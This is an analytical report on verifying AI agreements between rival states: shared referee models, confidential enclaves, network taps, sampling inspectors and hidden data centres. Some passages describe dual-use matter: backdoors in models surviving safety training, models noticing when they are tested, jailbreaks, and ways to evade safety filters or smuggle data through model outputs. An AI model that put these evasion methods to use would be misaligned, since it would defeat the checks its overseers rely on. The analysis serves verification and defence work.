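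A closed model may be stronger, and a party without a copy can't practice exploiting it beforehand, but it is also harder to examine. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators now need to examine a model's internals as well as question it from outside, because models increasingly notice when they are being tested. To allow this, the owner would have to show a rival its weights, which is the kind of exposure the arrangement is meant to avoid. The alternative is for the rival to take the owner's word. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk of deliberately engineered misalignment in its models as low, but Beijing would be unlikely to accept that from an American company.

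The states could also train a referee together. Both would see all the data, so each could check it for poisoned documents. They would have to pay for the training and reveal some of their methods, and either might still slip in a few hundred poisoned documents. It would be cheaper to start from an open model and do only the later stage of training together. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* found that national bias arises in that stage. A backdoor already in the open model might survive, since earlier experiments cited by Lamerton and Roger found that backdoors can persist through safety training.

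If each state supplies one model, neither has to trust the other's. How well this works depends on how often the two models make the same mistake and on what happens when they disagree.

### Two models that each miss a tenth of violations

Suppose A's model and B's model read 100,000 of A's files, of which 100 break the agreement. Each model misses 10 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the compliant files. Either model alone would miss 10 violations and raise about 2,000 false alarms.

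If the two models' errors are independent, a violation escapes an "either flags" rule only when both models miss it, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. Under a "both must flag" rule, a violation escapes if at least one model misses it, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 per cent.

Now suppose that when one model makes a mistake, the other makes the same mistake half the time. Both miss a violation with probability 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent, and at least one misses it with probability 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.05, or 15 per cent. The same calculation gives the false-alarm rates.

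| Errors | Rule | Violations missed, of 100 | Compliant files wrongly flagged, of 99,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Either flags | 1 | about 4,000 |
| Independent | Both must flag | 19 | about 40 |
| Half shared | Either flags | 5 | about 3,000 |
| Half shared | Both must flag | 15 | about 1,000 |

Shared errors make the "either flags" rule miss five times as many violations. Under the "both must flag" rule, they slightly reduce missed violations but produce 25 times as many false alarms. Harack and colleagues also multiply together the failure rates of separate checks, on the condition that the checks are fully independent.

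Models from rival countries may not meet that condition. The American and Chinese models in *PowerBench* leaned the same way, and so did the twenty that Haslett and colleagues tested. When Martorell and colleagues compared possible judges, majority votes by panels of five models did worse than the single judge they had chosen, which suggests that adding models does not reliably cancel errors. None of these studies measured how often two models overlook the same violation, which A and B would need to know before choosing a rule.

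The table also assumes that both models report what they find. If A's model secretly passes everything A does, the "both must flag" rule misses all 100 violations, while "either flags" still catches the 90 that B's model finds. But "either flags" would let B's model flag A without grounds.

Releasing a verdict only when the models agree avoids both problems, because neither model can produce a false verdict alone. If their errors were independent, the models would agree on "violation" for 81 of the 100 violations, agree on a false "compliant" for one, and disagree on 18, leaving those without a verdict. If half the errors were shared, the numbers would be 85, five and 10. This seems the best of the three rules for rivals, but someone has to settle the disagreements. In this example the models would also disagree about 2,000 to 4,000 compliant files, far too many for a human assessor to settle,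 so the states would do better to ask a few questions about whole projects than one about every file.

A 10 per cent miss rate is also an average over ordinary violations. A state that intends to cheat will look for violations that both models miss, and if the models are open, it can search in private.

### Who watches the watchers

A dishonest test could also expose A's secrets. In an appendix on the "Who watches the watchers?" problem, Harack and colleagues imagine a verifier who tests whether the prover's model recognises a certain military camouflage pattern. The answer might reveal a weakness in the prover's army. So in the biological weapons test, something has to check B's secret questions before they reach A's model. If a secret program does the checking, A and B need a way to check that program, and so on.

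Harack and colleagues offer five partial remedies and leave a robust solution to others. For example, assessors from neutral states could see more of the secret material than either rival would show the other. The states could also publish a program that checks tests, which B could learn to evade, but only with some effort. Or several parties could each write a secret checking program and investigate when the results differed.

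Another remedy requires B to declare exactly what its test is for and how it is built. The checking program then replaces some of B's questions at random with public ones on the same subject. If B's declaration is true, the test should behave much as before. A sharp change would suggest that B's questions have another purpose.

The last remedy is to have B commit to its questions before it sees the code that will check them. If B has included the camouflage question, it must either risk discovery or refuse a reasonable check, which would embarrass it in front of other states. This should work well against a covert adversary, but B can prepare its next test to pass any check it has already seen, so the states would need a steady supply of new checks.

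## Giving a rival private access to a powerful model

If State B wants to use State A's model for its own work rather than as a referee, A would be helping a rival with work that A cannot see.

China has already asked an American company for this kind of access, though perhaps not under these conditions. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company withheld it from the public. Anthropic gave the model to the US government and more than 40 organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses first. La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic* reports that a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials at a meeting in Singapore that month to give Beijing access too. Anthropic refused. The request was unofficial, but American officials thought it practically certain that the Chinese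 government had directed it.

### What each side could gain

Chinese officials argue that they need powerful models to find flaws in their own critical infrastructure. But a state would be very reluctant to send a rival a list of unrepaired flaws in its power grid. The Shanghai scholar Wu Xinbo says China worries about American AI companies collecting customers' data and sharing it with the US government or military, according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*. Confidential inference would address that worry. As *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out, a provider that can't read its users' queries can't be forced to hand them over. A company could also use a rival's model to search its own training code for safety faults without showing anyone the code.

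A would want something in return. La Nación reports that people in the AI industry are trying to persuade China to stop releasing its most powerful models openly, because hackers can download them too. A could offer defensive help if B agreed to keep such models closed or to limit the size of its training runs. Two companies with similarly powerful models might trade access instead.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests sharing AI resources to persuade less advanced states to join an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a rule or verifiable expectation that the owners of leading models share access to them, possibly at a market price.

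### Would access make B less eager to race?

B builds its own frontier model partly because it fears what will happen if only A has one. If B can count on using A's best model, coming second harms it less, and it has less to gain from a programme of its own.

How far this holds depends on the risk of being cut off. Suppose that B's own frontier model would be worth 150 to B, in arbitrary units, and cost 100, a net gain of 50. Access to A's model is worth 120, because A refuses some uses, and costs 20, a net gain of 100. If B lost only the 120 when cut off, it would do better to rely on A as long as the chance of a cut-off was below 42 per cent. But A is most likely to cut B off in a crisis, when B has no replacement ready. If that did B a further 200 of damage, the chance would have to be below 16 per cent.

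Recent experience suggests that the risk is high even for friends. In early June 2026, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos. Days later a US order barred foreigners from using the model, and the EU lost its access, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summed up the message to foreigners as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI." *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives an older example, in which Britain and Canada could not get access to the atomic bomb after World War II.

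Harack and colleagues think continued access depends on political commitment, and that technology can't guarantee it while the owner controls the machines. B could promise restraint only for as long as it has access. That helps only if B can restart its own programme quickly, so it would probably keep a smaller one going.

Access also strengthens an opponent. La Nación reports, citing former officials, that Washington wants to delay China's purchases of advanced chips so that American intelligence agencies can use the new model to get into sensitive Chinese networks. Each repair that B made with A's help would remove one such way in. B might also use the model to speed up its own AI research, even if having access made that research less urgent.

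A borrowed model also doesn't replace one of B's own. A would not knowingly help with B's military plans, and B would still have to worry about hidden loyalties in the model. B can check a reported flaw by reproducing it, but it can't easily tell whether the model has left any out. A's model might truthfully report 99 flaws and omit the one that A's spies are using. The US government has similar doubts about Chinese models. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, citing supply-chain and data-security risks. An enclave could help with data security, but it would not show that the model was honest.

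The argument is therefore stronger for states that could not compete anyway. Harack and colleagues expect most states to be unable to build their own AI data centres for several years. China can build them, and its models are improving. In May 2026 some American officials put the US lead at nine months to a year. But in late June, Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reported that Chinese models were closing the gap and cost much less. According to Global Times, DeepSeek's V4 Pro costs about a fifth as much as Claude Opus 5.5 for the same amount of text. China might still make a specific concession in return for access to an American model, but access is unlikely to persuade it to stop building.

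### Why privacy also hides misuse

AI companies normally look for misuse in their users' data. When Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with stronger safeguards, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company needed the data to detect and study attacks on the safeguards. Testers had spent thousands of hours on such attacks without finding a jailbreak, or way round the safeguards, that worked across the board, but Anthropic expected someone to find one eventually. The rule was unpopular with ordinary customers, and a rival's ministry could hardly accept it.

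Seeing the data would not always show whether a user was defending a system or attacking it. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak that alarmed Washington in June was essentially a request for Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. B's ministry would make the same request about the software that runs its grid. Harack and colleagues note that a model may be unable to tell a defender from an attacker, because the two can send identical queries.

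The problem is worst for software that both countries use. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* mentions that Mythos found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used media library. A ministry that learned of such a flaw first could repair its own computers and attack everyone else's. The states could agree that the enclave will report any flaw in a listed public program to its maintainers, after a delay long enough for B to protect itself. This would reveal little about B, since many organisations use the same programs, but it would not protect A's private software if B had stolen a copy.

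### Filters that run inside the enclave

Another proposal, described in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), is to move the monitoring into the enclave. Every prompt would pass through a safety classifier, a program trained to recognise dangerous requests, and the answer could go through a similar check. Anything suspicious would go to a second private model, which would decide what to do about it. The enclave would keep a tamper-evident log of how much computing each job used. A could also receive a daily count of blocked requests, or just an alarm when the count passes a limit.

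The filters are part of the attested program, so A can confirm that they are running and B can confirm that nothing else gets out. A daily yes-or-no alarm would reveal at most 365 bits a year about B's work, while a daily count between 0 and 1,000 could reveal about ten times as much.

These filters should catch many requests that nobody defending a power grid would make, such as for help growing a dangerous virus. They are less useful when an attack looks like ordinary work. Suppose B sends 10,000 requests a day, ten of them for attacks, and the classifier flags 90 per cent of the attacks and 1 per cent of everything else. It would flag about 109 requests a day, compared with about 100 if B were honest. An honest count would vary by about ten from day to day, so A would notice nothing unusual.

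The second model could help a lot. If it cleared 95 per cent of the false alarms and kept 90 per cent of the real ones, about 13 alarms would remain for a dishonest B and 5 for an honest one. But the two models may make the same mistakes, and neither has information about what B will do with the answer.

B could also split an attack into harmless-looking steps and spread them over several weeks. A filter could detect the pattern only by storing B's requests, and then anyone who broke into the enclave could take a month of B's secrets at once.

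The parties would also disagree about who may examine the filter. If B has a copy, it can privately test requests against it until they pass. If the filter is secret, A could make it react to the name of a particular power station and learn from the count whether B was working there. One compromise is to show B the program but keep the classifier's weights secret, and to tell A only whether the alarm went off each day. A could still misuse the alarm, but would learn at most one bit a day from it.

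If someone found a new jailbreak, A would want to change the filter within hours, but B would want time to inspect the new version. A's safest option would be to suspend the service until B accepted the change. A would also be slower to learn of jailbreaks that B discovered, because it could not study B's requests.

A host could disable even a good filter through a setting that the enclave's measurement leaves out, and the hash would not change. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI service in which the security firm Trail of Bits stressed the danger of such settings.

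An alarm would also be weak evidence against a covert adversary. A could stop the service but could not show other governments what B had asked, and B could claim that A had adjusted the filter to create an excuse for stopping. B might clear its name by letting a neutral assessor read the flagged requests, if they were not too sensitive to share.

A would do better to limit what the service does as well as filter it. The model could supply fixes for flaws but refuse to write working attacks, although a skilled attacker can often work out a flaw from its fix. Harack and colleagues expect misuse to remain the main limit on sharing AI with other states, even after verification improves. They compare the problem to the long debate over whether the International Atomic Energy Agency's help with civil nuclear technology also helps states build weapons.

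### Protecting the weights, but not the skill

The enclave that hides B's queries from the host can also hide A's weights from both B and the host. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that a thief would have to break the same protections to get either the queries or the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic caution that these protections cover the weights only during inference, so a thief could still take them from a poorly secured backup.

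B might exploit a bug to smuggle the weights out in the model's answers, but a cap on use would make this too slow to be practical. If B were limited to 10,000 answers a day of 300 tokens each, copying a model with a trillion 16-bit weights would take almost 900 years.

B can copy much of what the model does without getting the weights. In distillation, a developer collects a model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. The same 10,000 answers a day would give B more than 3.6 million training examples a year, and all of them could be proper answers to permitted questions. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers, including Alibaba's Qwen team, of training models on Claude's answers. The Business Times reports that in July 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions on developers that steal intellectual property.

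Confidentiality would make distillation harder to detect, because A could not look for the long runs of varied questions it tends to require. The enclave could check for them, but it would again have to store B's questions. A could lower the cap or withhold the model's written reasoning, which is valuable training material. A could also restrict B to questions about B's own software, but B would then collect examples of the skill A least wants to spread.

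Refusing access doesn't remove the danger. ChinaTalk reports that programmers in China are keen users of Claude even though it is officially unavailable there. A determined developer can collect answers through ordinary accounts, so the confidential service would add to a risk that already exists.

### A model leased to an untrusted borrower

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, and the startup Mithril Security built a prototype that runs the owner's model on the borrower's computer. The institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) explains that a borrower who receives a model this way can normally copy its weights easily without the owner knowing.

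The prototype put the model inside an Intel SGX enclave, using Mithril's open-source program BlindAI, which the security firm Quarkslab had audited. The enclave was meant to hide the weights from the borrower, let the owner reliably measure how much computing the borrower used, and contain an off-switch the borrower could not remove. The Future of Life Institute imagined the United States leasing advanced models to its allies in this way.

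Its developers presented the prototype as a demonstration, not necessarily ready for use. It ran on Intel's general-purpose processors, which limited its performance, and some hardware attacks still needed countermeasures. Nvidia's enclaves have since largely solved the speed problem, but the attacks have become more serious. A borrower who extracted the machine's signing key, as the WireTap researchers did, could forge an attestation, and the owner would then send the key that decrypts the weights. An ally might not try this, but A should assume that B would, and should therefore lease its best model to B only at a site that B doesn't control.

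The meter creates a smaller problem, because A could infer from a sudden rise in use that B was dealing with an emergency. B could hide this by sending the same number of requests every day, using dummy requests to make up the total.

If B controls the network, it can block A's order to shut the model off. A more reliable design would have the enclave run only while it holds an unexpired permit signed by A. The length of the permit would determine how much notice B gets. With a 30-day permit, B could rely on the model for up to a month after A withdrew, but A would have to tolerate up to a month of misuse.

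B might still refuse any system that a rival can switch off. Harack and colleagues recall that when the United States considered sharing technology to secure Pakistan's nuclear weapons, Pakistan feared that the technology might let Washington stop it from using them. Nobody found a way to remove that doubt. B could reduce the danger by keeping the leased model out of systems that have to work in a war.

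A must also make sure that B can't run a second copy without the filters. Gloria Z points out that an attestation covers one enclave and doesn't show what else the same machine is doing. In a lease, the key service largely prevents B from running an unfiltered copy because it gives the key only to the approved program, but this protection fails if B can forge the attestation.

### Export controls on using a model

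A company can make these arrangements with a foreign rival only if its own government allows it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. Checking every user's nationality at short notice would have been nearly impossible, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. On 26 June the department let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions.

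Accounts of the motive differ. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about the jailbreak. A source told Semafor that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos (*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, later said that the aim was to keep infrastructure safe (Seth, 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*).

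The order probably rested on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department had often sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never one this broad. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) adds that the order stretched laws on transferring technology to cover merely using it.

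Frontier models usually stay on American servers, and foreigners use them over the internet. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) says it is unsettled whether this use counts as an export. If it does, an American company would still need a licence to serve B through even a perfect enclave, and the US government could end the service with a letter. Reddie also observes that regulators increasingly depend on providers to monitor users and judge their intentions. A company that couldn't read B's requests would have to persuade the government to accept the enclave's filters in place of its own monitoring.

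China's draft controls of October 2026 would treat remote use more leniently. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they list 23 AI technologies and cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese company could therefore let a foreign ministry query a model on a server in China, but might need permission to install the same model in a neutral country.

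Using American chips at a neutral site could also raise a legal problem. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to restrict China's access to advanced chips in overseas data centres that rent out computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A site that served Chinese users on such chips would probably need an exemption from the US government. The two governments could grant the permissions as part of an agreement, but two companies would have to obtain them before starting.

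## Checking a rival's AI work without seeing its secrets

States A and B may refuse to lend each other their models but still each want evidence that the other is keeping an agreement. Some rules, such as the biological weapons test, apply to a model. Others, such as a limit on the size of training runs, apply to what a data centre does from day to day. Researchers have carried out checks for the first kind of rule on small models, but checks for the second kind are mostly still proposals.

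### Testing a model when both sides have something to hide

The trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute dealt mainly with how two organisations agree on a program that will handle the secrets of both. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the steps. Each organisation kept its secret on its own server, beside a fake version in the same format. A researcher used the fakes to write the test, then submitted the code with rules on what could go in and come out. Both organisations read and signed the code, and either could check the attestation of the enclave, which ran on an Nvidia H100 in Microsoft's cloud. They then encrypted the real model and questions and sent them to the enclave, which returned the results to the researcher and shut down.

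The model was GPT-2, and the test was five rows from a set of biology questions. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes with everyone on one call, including 71 seconds of computing. A and B would take far longer, because each would search the other's code for tricks. The researcher could also see the model's architecture (how its layers fit together), which a leading developer would want to hide.

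In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues used a larger model and a fuller test. They ran Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud and gave it 500 prompts from each of three public test sets: one for general knowledge, one for the quality of summaries, and one for how often the model gave toxic replies.

Their enclave also publishes a signed record of the score, along with hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. If the model later runs in another enclave, that enclave can sign each answer and link it to the record, so a company's customers can confirm they are using the model that passed. B would gain less, because nothing forces A's army to run its models in such an enclave.

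| | Ordinary processor, enclave | Ordinary processor, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers, general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these prices the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The figure of 21.7 in the paper's introduction compares the GPU with an ordinary processor running without the enclave. The difference hardly matters for a small test. B's 200 questions, with answers of 300 tokens each, would take about nine hours and cost $3.50. An Nvidia enclave would remove most of the delay.

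The lower knowledge score is more worrying. Amazon's enclave had no GPU and little memory, so Schnabl and colleagues rounded the model's weights to 4 bits each, while the comparison run on a GPU used 16. They attribute the gap in scores to this rounding and to a difference in how much text the model could take in at once. A similar loss of knowledge could let a dangerous model pass a biological weapons test. The enclave can sign a statement that it made the rounded copy from A's original, but that doesn't show the two are equally dangerous, so B should insist on testing the full model.

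The parties also have to trust Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit in enclaves from several makers, though they recognise that one broken enclave could then leak the weights or the questions.

Neither trial used a model that its owner needed to keep secret. The largest models have to run across many GPUs, and Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between those GPUs could reveal proprietary information about the model.

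### Following one request through the checks

Even a perfect test covers only one model. A might run a different one, or use the approved model for something the agreement forbids. To detect either, B needs evidence of what A's machines did.

Cankaya traces how a single request would pass through MIRI's proposed system. Suppose one of A's ministries sends a prompt to a model in a monitored data centre. The prompt arrives over a network cable fitted with a tap, a device that copies everything crossing it. The tap can't identify which bytes belong to the prompt. It cuts the traffic into groups of packets, computes a hash of each group and sends only the hashes to the two states. It doesn't send timestamps, because their last digits could hide a message, so each state records when the hashes arrive.

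A keeps the original traffic and recomputes the hashes to check that the tap has sent B nothing else. A also writes a manifest, which lists what A claims each stretch of traffic was. B might see a coarse version, for example one labelling one run of hashes as an answer to a prompt and the next as a file download. This helps B choose what to examine, but B doesn't have to believe it.

Later, B picks some of the hashes at random, and A has to send the matching traffic into the isolated room with its three clusters. The computers there hash the traffic, compare the results with the hashes B received at the time, and reconstruct the prompt and answer. They rerun the model on the prompt to confirm that it gives the same answer. An AI inspector then reads the reconstructed job and judges whether the rules allowed it, and only the agreed verdict leaves the room.

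The order matters because A commits to its records before it learns which ones B will pick. This order also lets B recheck old records with better software, which may catch cheating that earlier software missed, provided A still has to keep the originals.

In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports on a two-day workshop in Berkeley, where the participants mostly agreed on a minimum version to build. This version combines devices added to existing data centres with an isolated cluster that checks what A has declared.

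### A gateway for a whole data centre

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published in June 2026, gives a more detailed design for the tap. It proposes a gateway between a data centre's network and the outside world, through which all traffic in or out must pass.

The gateway has to do more than hash, because A could hide messages in the packaging around the data. For example, A could convey about 15 bits by freely choosing a connection's port number. The gateway overwrites such fields with random numbers. To prevent either state from choosing these, each state's device commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines the two. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most messages hidden in the timing.

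A would have to store about 1,260 petabytes of data a year under the paper's assumptions of 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, with 200 bytes of formatting around every token. The hard disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. Compression and less wasteful formatting would cut the volume sharply.

Hashes can also reveal data that is easy to guess. If the gateway hashed each token separately, B could compute the hashes of all 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary and look up every word the model wrote. The paper estimates that one specialised chip could guess ordinary passages of up to about seven tokens within a month. It recommends putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many packets together.

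A could still smuggle information out in the model's answers. If the re-run tolerates small rounding differences, each token can carry about 0.1 bits of hidden data. With 200,000 GPUs at full capacity, that is 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Requiring the re-run to match to the last bit would prevent most of this leakage. A could also fake hardware failures and hide information in the timing of when an answer breaks off, but this would leak only about 1,000 bits a day.

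The gateway makes it hard for A to get the results of a secret job out of the building, so a secretly trained model would be stuck inside. It does not stop A from running the job, and one with a very short result, such as a yes or no, could still succeed. The method also fails if A has another way to send data out, such as a hidden radio or a signal on the power line.

Nobody has built the gateway. According to the paper, a demonstration should take a small team of engineers a few months, and the parts should cost much less than their salaries. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps on the much faster links between machines inside the data centre would cost 0.2 to 1.5 per cent of the data centre's price.

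### How many records B has to check

Re-running everything would require nearly as much computing as A used in the first place. B can get by with a small random sample. Suppose that a fraction p of A's records break the rules and B picks n of them at random. Each record is compliant with probability 1 − p, so all n are compliant with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that B finds at least one violation is therefore

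P(detect) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the records break the rules, 100 samples will include at least one violation 63.4 per cent of the time, and 300 samples will do so 95.1 per cent of the time. The total number of records makes almost no difference, so a huge data centre needs about as many samples as a small one. To be 95 per cent sure of finding a violation, B needs about 3/p samples, where p is the fraction of records that break the rules. If that fraction is one in a thousand, B needs about 3,000 samples.

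By the same rule, sampling is unlikely to catch rare violations. Cankaya gives the example of 200,000 GPUs that serve about 17 billion requests a day. If 1,000 of each day's requests helped someone design a weapon, 3,000 samples a day would have a 1 in 5,700 chance of finding any of them on a given day, and about a 6 per cent chance over a year. Sampling works against violations that take up a noticeable share of a data centre, such as an unapproved model in wide use. To catch a rare and dangerous request, the states would need a filter that reads every prompt, and they would face the problems that filters bring.

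Sampling also makes zero-knowledge proofs more practical. They are far too slow to cover all 17 billion requests, but Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs, or 0.05 per cent of the total, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a model with 13 billion parameters. If all of them passed, B could be 95 per cent confident that A had misreported less than 0.028 per cent of its requests. For a model 100 times as large, he estimates the same assurance would take 1,000 GPUs, assuming that the computation needed for each proof keeps growing as slowly with model size as it has in published tests.

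Proofs would let A keep its data off B's equipment, but someone would still have to judge whether each answer was allowed. Nobody has yet built proofs that reproduce a GPU's rounding exactly.

### An inspector that makes mistakes

The researchers Hausenloy and Li have built an AI inspector from Anthropic's Claude. As Cankaya describes it, the inspector reads measurements from AI hardware, such as power use, memory use and temperature, and returns a verdict, its confidence and the signals it relied on. In a demonstration, it judged whether a machine was training a model or running one, and how large the model was. Cankaya gives no figures for its accuracy.

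Deciding whether a ministry's prompts served a forbidden purpose is harder. Anthropic's Clio system comes closer to doing this. It analyses how customers use Claude and shows staff only general summaries. It catches coordinated misuse, but Anthropic has chosen not to connect it to automatic penalties.

The formula for sampling assumes an inspector that recognises every violation it reads. If it recognises only a fraction s, the chance of detection falls to

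P(detect) = 1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ

If the inspector misses half of all violations, the chance of finding at least one with 300 samples falls from 95.1 to 77.8 per cent. B can restore it by checking about 600 records, but only if the misses are roughly random. If A finds a disguise that always fools the inspector, s is zero and a larger sample doesn't help.

False alarms are harder to deal with, because a larger sample produces more of them. In the table, a cheating A breaks the rules in 1 per cent of its records. The last column shows how often an honest A would face at least one false accusation if the inspector wrongly flagged one compliant record in a thousand.

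| Records sampled | Violation found, perfect inspector | Violation found, inspector misses half | Honest A flagged at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 39.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 77.8% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 99.3% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 95.0% |

B therefore can't treat a single flag as proof that A cheated. If B checked 300 records a day, an honest A would have a 95 per cent chance of going a year without a flag only if the inspector wrongly flagged fewer than one in two million compliant records. A cheating A could also dismiss a real flag as a false alarm.

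Counting the flags works better. Suppose the inspector misses a fifth of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of compliant records. In a sample of 3,000 records, an honest A would get about 30 flags, while an A that broke the rules in 1 per cent of its records would get about 54. If B raised an alarm at 43 or more flags, it would catch the cheating A about 94 per cent of the time and wrongly accuse the honest A about 1.5 per cent of the time. This takes ten times as many samples as a perfect inspector would need. The computers in the isolated room could count the flags and release only one bit, showing whether the count had reached 43, so B would not see the count itself.

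This method also fails when violations are rare. If A broke the rules in only one record in a thousand, the expected number of flags would rise from 30 to about 32, and B could not distinguish that increase from chance.

The states can avoid most false alarms by choosing rules that an ordinary program can check, such as a requirement that models be on an approved list, over rules that require judging the purpose of a prompt. For unclear cases, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests increasingly severe steps. B would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the case, and only later demand that A pause a computing cluster or face a partial penalty.

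### RAND's six layers

Baker and colleagues, most of them at RAND, divide the verifier's work into four tasks. B has to confirm that A's declared jobs ran as described, that those jobs obeyed the rules, that A's known data centres did nothing else, and that A has no hidden ones. Re-running a job helps with the first task, while model tests and AI inspectors help with the second. The third requires B to account for all the computing A's known machines could have done.

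If A cheats, it will choose the method B is least likely to detect. If B would catch a false record 95 per cent of the time but a hidden data centre only 20 per cent of the time, A will build the hidden data centre, so B's overall chance of catching A is 20 per cent.

For this reason, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks. In principle, each layer could cover all four tasks by itself, so the others would provide backup.

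| Layer | How it would work | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of their work or refuse forbidden jobs | Most direct evidence of what a chip computed | Requires trust in the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy traffic between chips for comparison with A's declarations | Can be fitted to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
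| Analogue sensors | Meters show whether power use and other signals fit the declared work | Can be fitted to existing chips | Unsolved technical problems and a need for separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Simple and ready to use | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Simple, with precedents | Fails if staff can lie convincingly |
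| National intelligence | States spy on one another | One state can do it alone | Others cannot easily verify the findings |

The first layer could be the most precise but also the most expensive to repair. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors avoid this expense because they are separate from the AI chips.

Cankaya describes another way to look for hidden work on known machines by filling their memory with random numbers. B's equipment then requests some of the numbers, which the machine has to return very quickly. If A had kept a secret model in that memory, some of the numbers would have to be stored elsewhere, and fetching them would cause a measurable delay. Filling the fast memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, during which they could not do normal work. Nobody has yet shown that the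 timing can be used to reliably distinguish one server's memory from another's.

Baker and colleagues think determined states could probably get round the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people need much less preparation. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China could give human auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies instead of waiting for new technology. That would be quicker and might be acceptable in an emergency, but it would bring back the problem of inspectors learning secrets.

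### Data centres that nobody declares

An AI inspector can judge only the records it receives. If A doesn't declare a data centre, that site has no tap and produces no hashes, and the declared sites can still pass every check. The gateway paper leaves this problem out of scope.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate how small a hidden site must be to escape detection by other methods. A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. At the equivalent of 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. A site equivalent to 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container with nothing unusual on the outside.

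In one test, a program that searches satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records can also miss small sites, because a site with 100 chips uses about as much power as a medium-sized business. If a rival hides a site, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could go unnoticed.

How much this matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals to ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, 10,000 H100s would perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. They would reach 10²⁴ operations in three days, 10²⁵ in a month and 10²⁷ in almost eight years. A much smaller site could run a finished model, such as one that A had copied before the monitoring began. Baker and colleagues set out to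 verify only work that keeps thousands of chips busy for months.

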